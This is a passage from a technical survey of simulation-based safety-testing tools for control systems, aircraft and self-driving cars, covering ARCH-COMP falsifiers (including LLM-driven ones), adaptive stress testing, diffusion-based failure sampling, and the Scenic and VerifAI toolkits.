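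ATheNA lets an engineer add knowledge of the system to the search by writing a second score by hand. The tool then minimizes a weighted average of this score and the robustness. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, 2022) reports that the combination revealed more failures than existing tools. For the competition, the team reverse-engineered each model to write these scores. The score for the 120 speed limit rewards high throttle during the first 17 seconds and low braking, which is very nearly the solution, yet ATheNA failed in all ten runs. Its optimizer, simulated annealing, apparently couldn't get the throttle close enough to its maximum. Hand-written scores can also mislead the search. For a requirement about fourth gear, the team used only its own score and ignored robustness. In the free version, ATheNA never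 found a violation, while random sampling found a violation in three runs.

### Language models as search algorithms

Two recent tools use a large language model to search for failures. The model receives a description of the problem and the results of earlier tests, and outputs new input values. The simulator and the robustness calculation are the same as in other tools, so an error by the language model can waste a test but can't create a false counterexample.

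GLLMPro, from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, used OpenAI's GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier tests. The model proposes up to eight inputs at a time. The tool discards any that are malformed, out of range or repeated, and these don't count toward the 1,500 simulations. Each proposal includes a short reason and the earlier test it builds on, so an engineer can later see whether the input was chosen to explore or to refine.

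The team submitted results for 19 requirements, and GLLMPro succeeded in all ten runs on 16 of them. It broke the 120 speed limit with its first test every time and needed about five simulations for the pacemaker. It was the only 2026 entrant to succeed in every run on a stricter version of the magnet problem. It did badly on other requirements, such as the complicated rule about the gaps between the cars, where it succeeded in seven of ten runs with a mean of 251 simulations. Random sampling succeeded in all ten with a mean of 37.

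LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built on Ψ-TaLiRo, gives the language model more information. Its prompt includes the last ten tests, with the values of the relevant output signals over time. It also gives the *critical time*, the moment that determines the robustness score. For the near miss on the speed limit, the prompt includes the speed that determined the score, 119.6 at 20 seconds. The model proposes one input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

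The team ran the tool on 21 requirements in the free version, using OpenAI's smaller gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort, and compared it with the published 2025 results. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21, including two ties. It needed only one simulation in every run on six requirements, and never succeeded on four: two about gears, the stricter magnet problem and the steam condenser.

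To save money, the team allowed only 100 simulations per run, so a larger budget might have produced more successes. But the limit doesn't explain why the tool fell behind FReaK, which solved all four of those problems, averaging between 2 and 45 simulations on each. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the gear failures to the robustness score. The gear is a whole number, so the score stays flat over large areas and gives the model no indication of whether it is getting closer.

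Some of the 14 first places are also narrow. On two of the requirements that combine engine speed and car speed, LLM-Falsifier needed an average of 4.7 and 4.8 simulations, compared with 6.2 and 5.9 for FReaK. With ten runs each, these gaps could be due to chance. The lead is much larger on one of the magnet requirements, where FReaK needed 192 simulations and LLM-Falsifier needed one.

In the 2026 competition, ForeSee found a violation of a fuel-control requirement with its first test in all ten runs, although it doesn't use a language model and random sampling never found one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue that a purely numerical optimizer could hardly succeed on its first test, because it has no information yet, but ForeSee's starting point probably happens to be a violation. Extreme or very regular inputs are natural starting points for a person, a language model or a fixed rule,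 and uniform random sampling almost never produces them.

### What the signal names contribute

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt matter. In the first version, the inputs had only numbers, and the prompt gave the model only past inputs and their scores. They then added information in three steps. They used gpt-5-nano, a cheaper model, with low reasoning effort. The cells again show successful runs and mean simulations.

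| Requirement | Numbers only | Plus names and formula | Plus output values | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| Engine and car speed combined (limit of 50) | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| One of the magnet requirements | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| Complicated rule about gaps between cars | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

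For the speed limit, nearly all the gain comes from the second prompt. Once the prompt states that the inputs are throttle and brake and that speed must exceed 120, the answer is easy. An open-weight model the team also tested wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." The experiment can't isolate the effect of the names, because the team added them and the formula at the same time.

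Including output values in the prompt helps most on the combined requirement, because they give the model the car's speed even when the robustness score does not reflect it. This may also explain why GLLMPro, whose prompt has no output values, needed between 31 and 351 simulations on the four requirements of this type, while LLM-Falsifier needed between 3 and 5. GLLMPro was tested on the fixed version, which is harder, but random sampling needs only about twice as many simulations there as in the free version.

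The last two rows are evidence against explaining the results simply by the model's understanding. The model violates the magnet requirement on its first try even without names or a formula, so its knowledge of magnets can't be the reason. On the rule about gaps, the extra information made the search worse.

### Did the models know the benchmarks already?

The competition's models and reports are public, and some are years old, so a language model's training data may include them. The 2024 report also gives a plain-language summary of ATheNA's hand-written score for each requirement. A language model that had memorized the summary for the speed limit could use it to choose the right inputs, which are an open throttle and no braking.

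The prompt experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the model remembered the benchmark. Removing the names makes it harder both to reason about the car and to recognize the benchmark, so performance would drop under either explanation. The speed limit requirement doesn't call for memory, since anyone who can drive could suggest full throttle. The first-gear requirement provides some evidence against simple recall. The 2024 report describes throttle settings of about 35%, 0% and 50%, with strong braking, for that requirement, but LLM-Falsifier didn't violate it in any of its ten runs.

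A better test would use an unpublished model, or a known model with the same physics but different names and limits. The synthetic models would be a useful start because their signals have no physical meaning, but LLM-Falsifier's evaluation doesn't include them. Until someone runs such a test, the tool's results are good evidence about familiar systems with descriptive signal names, but weaker evidence about a company's unpublished model.

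### Why there is no winner

The organizers decline to name a winner. Khandait and colleagues explain that no tool is better than all the others on every problem, that not every team could handle every requirement or input format, and that some tools need tuning for each experiment. Anyone ranking the tools would also have to decide how to treat missing results. CRLFal, for example, looks excellent on the transmission and the cars, but it has no results for the pacemaker or the fuel controller.

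The figures don't include setup effort. ATheNA's team had to study each model before writing a score, and FlexiFal's team chose the size of its starting dataset by trial and error. An engineer testing one new system may spend more time on setup than on the search.

Run time is also missing. Earlier editions reported the share of time each tool spent on simulation, but the organizers dropped this figure in 2024 after finding that teams calculated it differently. The omission matters a great deal for language models. Each step of LLM-Falsifier on the transmission took about 82 seconds with gpt-5-mini, and the combined requirement with a speed limit of 35 took 3.3 steps on average, or about four and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 74 simulations in the free version, so it would finish sooner if each simulation took less than about 3.6 seconds. With a simulator as slow as the LuxSpace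 satellite model, the language model's run time would hardly matter.

No commercial product took part in 2026, so buyers cannot use the results to compare commercial products with the free tools. The problems are also much simpler than a complete self-driving car. The transmission model has two inputs and no road, and the five cars follow one another without cameras, pedestrians or lane changes. The results can help a team shortlist tools for a control system in Simulink, but they are much less useful for choosing a tool to test driving software that interprets camera images.

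## The AST Toolbox: finding the most likely failure

The tools in ARCH-COMP look for any input that breaks a requirement, however improbable. In traffic, this can produce useless results. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. The paper's method, adaptive stress testing (AST), searches for the most likely failure under a disturbance model. Engineers can apply it to their own systems with the AST Toolbox, a free Python package from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory.

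AST treats the search as a series of decisions. At each time step, a learning algorithm acts as an adversary and picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. The simulator then advances one step, and the algorithm receives a reward. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which disturbances lead to a high total reward.

### The reward and its maximum

The reward depends on the state s and the disturbance x:

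- log p(x | s) at each step while the run continues
- R_E, a bonus of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing

The disturbance model supplies p(x | s), the probability density of x in state s. The total for a run is:

G = Σ log p(x | s) + (R_E if the run fails, −d if it doesn't)

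A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the first term is the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. Every failing run gets the same bonus, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable one.

But a failing run has the highest total of all only if the bonus and the miss penalty are large enough. Here are three possible runs of a car, with invented numbers:

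| Run | Log-probability | Outcome | Total with R_E = 0 | Total with R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | −5 | Misses by 8 m | −13 | −13 |
| Mild sensor errors | −20 | Collision | −20 | 80 |
| Extreme sensor errors | −45 | Collision | −45 | 55 |

Without a bonus, ordinary driving scores highest, so the search settles on a run that doesn't fail. With a bonus of 100, the more probable collision scores highest. Lee and colleagues state this condition, but Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, note that the bonus is generally zero. The miss penalty then has to be large even for a near miss. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a later variant that uses a constant penalty for every run that doesn't fail, plus an optional term that ranks those runs.

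### Connecting a simulator

The search algorithm controls the simulator through three functions:

- *Initialize* resets the simulator to its starting state.
- *Step* applies a disturbance and moves forward one time step. It returns the probability of that step, whether a failure occurred and, in Lee and colleagues' version, the miss distance.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or at the time limit.

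None of these functions exposes the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues couldn't see that state because the US aviation regulator gave them the collision-avoidance software as a compiled library. Their algorithm passes *Step* only a seed for the random number generator, and the simulator draws the disturbance from its own model. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by restarting and replaying the seeds up to that point. This works only if all the simulator's randomness comes from the seeded generator.

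Almost any simulator with a controllable seed can meet these requirements, but reporting the probability of each step is harder. Moss and colleagues point out that the user may need full access to the model of the surroundings, even though the system under test stays a black box. A commercial simulator that generates traffic using undisclosed rules may not provide these probabilities.

According to the AST Toolbox documentation, the user of the Python toolbox writes three classes. One defines the possible states and disturbances, one defines the reward, and one connects the simulator. The toolbox then wraps the simulator as a "gym" environment, a standard format that existing reinforcement learning software can use.

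### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is the sequence of seeds that leads to it. Every run starts at the root. At a node that it has visited N times, the algorithm tries a new seed if it has tried fewer than k·N^α there. Otherwise it reuses the seed with the highest value of

Q + c·√(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed and n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it. The second term favors seeds with few trials. When the run leaves the tree, the algorithm adds a node, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. With Lee and colleagues' settings (k = 0.5, α = 0.85), a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. The limit on new seeds forces the search to return to promising ones.

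However, consecutive seeds, such as 41 and 42, may produce completely different disturbances, so the algorithm can't make a good disturbance slightly stronger or weaker by adjusting the seed.

Deep reinforcement learning works with the disturbances themselves. A neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the tool draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, a training method called trust region policy optimization adjusts the network in small steps toward higher rewards. The simulator has to accept disturbance values as input. Ideally it also reveals its state, but if it can't, the network can use the history of disturbances instead. Koren's *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021) lists deep reinforcement learning among the toolbox's solvers, along with Go-Explore, which saves promising states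 and explores further from them.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It has since become the standard successor to TCAS. In the simulations, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Pilots always obeyed instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The adversary controlled how they flew when they were not following an instruction.

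The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds for each, and found near-collisions in 18. The results for the other 82 are inconclusive. As with the truck, 18 in 100 is not a failure rate, and the team had also chosen starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision. In a separate comparison on 100 encounters with equal computing time, random sampling found no near-collisions.

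Encounters between three aircraft produced near-collisions in 25 of 100 cases, and some of these exposed a design flaw. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so all three can receive conflicting messages. They then all get the same instruction and fly toward one another without gaining vertical separation. AST found this flaw without any access to the design. The ACAS X developers already knew about it, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it.

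Other failures were less useful. In some, the pilot maneuvered hard against the instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived toward another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues say such maneuvers are even rarer in reality than in their model, because the model leaves out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. ACAS X could guard against them by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

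Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS by running a simulator of each with the same seeds. The reward was higher for runs in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS, which they report as 39.3% more for TCAS. But the search kept ten runs per starting position, so many of these may be variants of one another. The number of distinct starting positions is more informative, at 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, and its failures showed that this can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

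### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used AST on a simple driving program approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the adversary set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The program's deliberate weakness was that it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

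The team compared the two solvers in three scenarios. The table gives the number of simulator steps and the total reward. A reward closer to zero means the disturbances were closer to normal behavior.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting close to the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
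| One pedestrian, starting 2 m farther back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found a better failure than tree search every time. Koren and colleagues say that it needed less than 1% of the steps, but in the second scenario the figure is 43%. They calculated the tree search totals by multiplying the average for one search by 100, the number of searches they considered necessary for confidence in the result. A single tree search took an average of about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single search, deep learning needed about one-sixth of the steps in the first scenario and one-sixteenth in the third, but 43 times as many in the second.

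Much of the difference in reward comes from small sensor errors that tree search couldn't remove. Without them, tree search would have had a reward of −71 in the first scenario, close to deep learning's −62.

The reward doesn't quite measure probability. Koren and colleagues replaced log p with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance of a disturbance from its average, in standard deviations. Under their normal distribution, log p falls with the square of M, while the substitute falls much more slowly. Ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation each are e^45 times more probable than one disturbance of 10 standard deviations followed by nine steps with none. Yet the sequence with the single large disturbance gets the higher total reward, −2.4 against −6.9. The search could therefore miss the most likely failure even with a perfect solver.

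Only the second scenario exposed the program's weakness. In the other two, Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for walking into the car's path, so the designer learns little about how to improve the car. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of blame.

### A flight-management system

Moss and colleagues tested the trajectory predictor in a commercial flight-management system that was still in development. The predictor calculates the path an aircraft will fly through a list of waypoints. They counted a failure when the predictor's length for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from the turn's angle and radius. The adversary placed up to 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and set the wind at each one. The predictor needs a complete flight plan, so the tool ran it only once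 per attempt, after choosing all the waypoints.

Each method had 5,000 attempts:

| Method | Failures | First failure at attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method (a form of importance sampling) | 24 | 249 |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | – |

The developers had been testing with routes from the navigation database, so their usual tests would probably have missed these failures. Many occurred when two successive waypoints were identical, but AST also found failures when waypoints were distinct but close together. In one case they were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

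The 4,394 failures represent a smaller number of separate faults. Once tree search has found a failure, it keeps returning to the same region to improve the score, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some failures differ only slightly. They would have to run each case through the complete flight-management system to see whether it affects a flight.

The study is weaker evidence that AST found *likely* failures. Moss and colleagues changed the reward to include severity by multiplying log p − d by 100 whenever a run fails, where d is negative for a failure and more negative for a severe one. If log p is −200, a mild failure with d = −50 scores −15,000, while a near miss with d = 50 scores higher, at −250. The search therefore avoids mild failures, even if they are more likely than severe ones.

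The paper also gives AST's failures a relative likelihood of 13.1, compared with 1 for random sampling, and describes them as more likely. But it defines relative likelihood as a ratio of log-likelihoods. With the distributions the team used, both logarithms are negative, so a ratio above 1 would mean that AST's failures were *less* likely.

### How far to trust "most likely"

The failure that AST finds depends on the disturbance model. In the crosswalk study's model, the pedestrian on average walks straight ahead, regardless of the approaching car. Koren and colleagues chose the spread of the pedestrian's accelerations to make pedestrians cross the road, and left a more realistic model to future work. A different spread could change which collision ranks as most likely.

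Lee and colleagues also assume that the disturbances at different time steps are independent, which can make persistent faults look far too unlikely. Suppose a sensor reads 2 standard deviations too high for 50 steps. Under a normal distribution, each step lowers the log-probability by 2 compared with a perfect reading, or by 100 in total. Under the model, this is practically impossible, although a single calibration fault could cause it. To find such failures, the user has to include the fault in the model.

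Even with a good model, the search may not reach the maximum. Tree search is certain to find the best run only as the number of attempts approaches infinity. In the crosswalk study, deep learning found a better-scoring failure in every scenario, so tree search had missed the maximum each time. A user who ran tree search alone could not have known this from the output. Warner and colleagues saw the same weakness in their truck experiment.

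### Sampling the range of failures

One response is to draw samples from all failures in proportion to their probability, instead of searching for the single most likely one. In the earlier pedestrian example, AST would ideally return the 1-second limit, while a sampler would return many longer delays, averaging 1.2 seconds. In a system with several kinds of failure, the sampler would ideally return examples of each.

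*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), by Delecki and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. The network starts with random noise and turns it, step by step, into a sequence of disturbances. Few early samples cause failures, so the training works toward them in stages:

1. The network generates disturbances, and the simulator runs each one.
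2. The method ranks the runs by robustness and sets a threshold that only the lowest-scoring fraction falls below.
3. The network trains on all runs so far that fall below the threshold, and the cycle repeats.

The threshold drops from round to round until the training data consists of failures.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested a diffusion model on several driving scenarios, using collisions from random sampling as the reference. Up to 21.34% of the generated sensor errors led to collisions. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few of two kinds of collision and too many of a rare third kind. The diffusion model generally matched the variety of the reference collisions better, and it had a higher failure rate than the cross-entropy method in all but that one scenario. But random sampling had to produce enough collisions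 to serve as a reference, so the experiment doesn't show how well the diffusion model works when failures are as rare as those of ACAS X.

Another response is to help engineers make sense of a large set of failures. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) presents a method that generates signal temporal logic formulas describing which disturbances cause a failure. An engineer can read such a formula more easily than thousands of nearly identical runs. NASA describes a similar feature in its AST software, AdaStress, which uses decision trees to find patterns in failures.

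### Which versions are still maintained

The AST Toolbox is available under the permissive MIT license, but its development appears to have stopped. The repository record for Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2018) shows the last change in December 2022 and 22 open issues. Updates to the libraries it uses have caused conflicts, so the installation instructions call for installing it only through Docker, which packages software with the older libraries it needs. The promised fix had not appeared by August 2025.

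The Julia packages are no better maintained. ASTModels.jl, the companion to the original AdaptiveStressTesting.jl, last changed around 2018 and specifies Julia 0.6, which predates the first stable version of the language (Ecosyste.ms, *ASTModels.jl*). Moss (2021) presents a successor with more solvers, *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, and used it for the trajectory predictor. By mid-2026, that package had not changed in more than two years (Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, *POMDPStressTesting.jl*). NASA's AdaStress accepts both simulators controlled by seeds and simulators that expose their random variables. Its latest release was already about two years old in 2024 (Ecosyste.ms, *AdaStress*).

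Newer Julia code appears throughout the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (MIT Press, 2026), which covers falsification, failure probability and formal methods. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) says that a free PDF of the book is available. The related Stanford course has a project on finding the most likely failure and uses a package called StanfordAA228V.jl. The package requires Julia 1.11 or later, so it runs on a current version of the language. But it is teaching material, and a company would still have to connect its own simulator.

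Stanford's SISL has also applied AST to language models, and its Python toolbox for this, *astra-rl* (2025), was still receiving updates in September 2025. An engineer with a vehicle or aircraft simulator may do better to write a new implementation than to repair an old one. Lee and colleagues' complete tree search takes only 44 lines of pseudocode, and most of the work is building the disturbance model and connecting the simulator.

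## Scenic and VerifAI: describing scenes and testing systems that see

To test a driving system that uses a camera, a tool has to specify a whole scene, including the road, other vehicles, people and light. Picking positions at random doesn't work. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic* that a dozen randomly placed cars would face sideways or backward, or overlap. Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets an engineer describe which scenes make sense. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and the behavior of the road users in them. About 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic.

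VerifAI, a toolkit from the same group, uses Scenic programs for testing. It samples a scene from a program, runs it in a simulator and checks the run against a specification. It can use the result to choose the next scene.

### A pedestrian behind a parked car

This program, in the style of Scenic 3, describes a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. It uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and assumes a map with parking space along the curb.

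```
1  param map = localPath('town.xodr')
2  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
3  ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior
4  spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
5  parked = new Car left of spot by 0.25
6  ped = new Pedestrian ahead of parked by Range(0.5, 2),
7      facing 90 deg relative to roadDirection,
8      with regionContainedIn None,
9      with behavior CrossingBehavior(ego, threshold=Range(8, 20))
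10 require (distance to parked) > 25
11 terminate after 20 seconds
```

- Line 1 loads a road map.
- Line 2 loads the CARLA library, which defines cars, pedestrians and what they can do.
- Line 3 puts the car under test at a random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic. The built-in lane-following behavior stands in for the driving software that a real test would connect here.
- Line 4 picks a random point on the part of the curb that this car can see.
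- Line 5 parks a second car a quarter of a meter from the curb at that point.
- Line 6 puts a pedestrian between 0.5 and 2 meters in front of the parked car.
- Line 7 turns the pedestrian toward the middle of the road.
- Line 8 lets the pedestrian start on the roadway and not only on a sidewalk.
- Line 9 makes the pedestrian start walking when the car under test comes within a certain distance, which Scenic draws at random between 8 and 20 meters. The ready-made behavior adjusts the walking speed so that both reach the same spot at the same time.
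- Line 10 discards scenes in which the parked car is 25 meters away or less at the start.
- Line 11 ends the run after 20 seconds.

Each run draws a new location, new car models, a new gap and a new starting distance. Scenic also works out the dependencies between properties. For example, the position of the parked car's center depends on the car's width, which depends on the model. Scenic forbids overlapping cars by default, so the program doesn't have to.

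Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial explains that Scenic discards any simulation that violates a *require* statement and draws a new one. A safety rule therefore belongs in VerifAI's monitor, not in a *require* statement. If an engineer wrote "require that the car always stays 2 meters from the pedestrian," Scenic would discard exactly the failures she was looking for.

The program also doesn't guarantee that the parked car hides the pedestrian. Adding *require not (ego can see ped)* would keep only the scenes where the pedestrian starts out of sight. This requires Scenic 3.0 or later, because earlier versions' visibility checks ignored objects that block the view, according to the release notes.

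### From scenes to failures and training data

According to SLEBOK's *VerifAI* entry, the user must provide a system that runs in a simulator, a model of the environment and a property to check. The environment model is typically a Scenic program. The property can be a temporal logic formula, in which case VerifAI computes its robustness as S-TaLiRo and Breach do.

In its simplest mode, VerifAI draws values from the distributions in the program. The user can also have VerifAI choose some of the values, such as the pedestrian's starting distance, with a search method. For example, the cross-entropy method starts from the original distribution and shifts it toward values that tend to cause failures.

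VerifAI stores the failing runs in a table and can cluster them to find patterns. An engineer can also write a failing scene as a Scenic program and vary one feature at a time. Fremont and colleagues did this with SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in images. They started from one image it got wrong, traced the error to a gap in its training data and replaced part of the data. In another experiment, the network did poorly when one car partly hid another. Replacing some of the training images with images of this kind considerably improved its performance on such cases without lowering it on the original test images. The images came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on real photographs.

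The toolkit has at least one industrial use in aviation. Fremont and colleagues applied it to an aircraft navigation system from Boeing in the flight simulator X-Plane. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) describes the work as falsifying, debugging and retraining a system that taxis an aircraft. It also uses Scenic and VerifAI to test a self-driving car's network for predicting where other vehicles will go.

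### Searching only where the camera matters

Scenic reduces a scene to a few meaningful numbers, but each simulation with a camera is still expensive, and in many of them the camera makes no difference. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid these wasted runs. Their method tests the controller without the real image classifier first. It uses two stand-ins, one that is always right and one that is always wrong, and sorts the starting conditions by the results:

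- If the system fails even with perfect perception, the camera is not to blame.
- If it passes even when perception is always wrong, camera errors don't matter.
- If it passes with perfect perception and fails with wrong perception, the camera decides the outcome. Dreossi and colleagues call these cases the *region of uncertainty*.

In the last group only, the method searches for pictures that the real classifier misclassifies. It then runs the complete system with those pictures to check whether the error causes a failure.

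The team tried this on a model of an automatic emergency brake. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 meters away. Radar measures the distance within 30 meters, so the camera matters only beyond that. The team used Breach for the two runs with stand-ins.

For the picture search, the team pasted a car into an image of a desert highway and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested 1,000 combinations spread evenly over the possible range. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. With a dark picture of a car in that position, the simulated car failed to stop from 25 mph at 40 meters. It also failed from 27 mph at 45 meters. When the team moved the car to one side in the picture used in that test, the network recognized it and the brake worked.

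Some errors were not dangerous. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 meters away, but the brake relies on radar at that distance. A test of the network alone would have counted this miss as a failure, the same as a dangerous one.

The method can miss failures, because an always-wrong classifier is not necessarily the worst one. A classifier that alternates between right and wrong could cause controller errors that neither stand-in reveals. Dreossi and colleagues also allow users to skip the always-wrong run and search every case that passes with perfect perception, which avoids this problem but makes the search larger. The user also had to define by hand how a position in the picture corresponds to a distance on the road. A real car combines several sensors and processes video, and Dreossi and colleagues say the method would need to be scaled up substantially for production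 systems.

### Repeating simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked whether failures found with Scenic and VerifAI also happen to a real car. They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, at the GoMentum Station test site in California. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian who was crossing hesitated and then walked on.

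The Scenic program varied three numbers: how long the pedestrian waited before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far he walked before hesitating (4 to 7 meters), and how long he hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other. VerifAI ran 1,294 tests in the LGSVL simulator, using a detailed digital copy of the site, and about 2% were unsafe.

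The team chose seven of these tests and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to those of failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with settings far from any failure | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs that simulation predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of those predicted to be safe were safe.

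These percentages are rough. The eight runs were repeats of only two tests, and even if they had been independent, the true share of confirmed failures could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. But the simulations clearly helped the team choose which tests to run on the track. If failures there were as rare as in simulation, 23 randomly chosen runs would probably have produced none. Choosing well matters because track testing takes a lot of time and labor. Eight people needed half a day just to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

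The distances matched less well than the verdicts. In one test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 meters in one run. Another test produced minimum distances between 3.4 and 14.4 meters in five runs on the track. Fremont and colleagues give several possible reasons:

- The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone had to start it by hand when a timer ran out.
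- GPS errors could change the car's starting position.
- The simulator didn't model the car's motion exactly. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the real road slopes slightly uphill.
- The simulated laser scanner recorded fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were artificial.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

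Apollo's behavior also varied from run to run. The team simulated four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian timing recorded on the track. The five simulated paths for each run differed from one another, although LGSVL is deterministic. They differed more from the real path, by 5 to 11 meters or seconds at the worst point. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulation was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

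The recordings also suggest why the six runs were unsafe. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that he would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding to him and trying to pass first. A test of the perception software alone would probably have missed five of the six problems. The software dates from January 2019, so the failures are weak evidence about current driving systems.

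A cheaper check uses recordings a company already has. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) shows how to turn a Scenic program into a search query for labeled real-world data. If a system fails in a simulated scenario, engineers can look for real images that match the scenario and check whether the system fails on those too. This works only for situations that have already been recorded and labeled, which may exclude the most dangerous ones.

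### Language models that write the programs

An engineer has to learn Scenic before using it, and several research groups now have language models write Scenic programs from a plain description. ScenicNL (2024) was an early system of this kind. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) generates a program in several rounds and retrieves reference material to help the model. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares small and large models on the task.

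The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct near-accidents from crash reports. The prompt explains Scenic and its syntax, gives several descriptions with matching programs, and ends with a one-paragraph description of the new case. Most of the resulting programs follow Scenic's structure and syntax closely, but minor errors remain, especially in complicated spatial relations and behaviors.

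Such errors can be hard to notice because the program may still run. If a model wrote "behind parked" instead of "ahead of parked" in line 6 of the example, the pedestrian would stand on the near side of the parked car, in plain view of the approaching car. VerifAI would then run thousands of simulations of the wrong scenario. Scenic can draw a diagram of each scene it generates, so a person can catch this kind of mistake by looking at a few diagrams. Mistakes in timing or in a probability distribution are harder to see.

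Another use is to make scenarios more dangerous. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) builds on ChatScene, an earlier system that uses a language model to build a library of Scenic code fragments. ChatScene mainly produced near misses, and the newer work changes its scenarios to produce collisions, which can supply training or test data.

### Current state

Both projects are active, with new releases on PyPI on May 7, 2026 for Scenic and May 8 for VerifAI. VerifAI has supported Scenic 3 since June 2023, according to the changelog in Safety CLI's *Verifai* entry.

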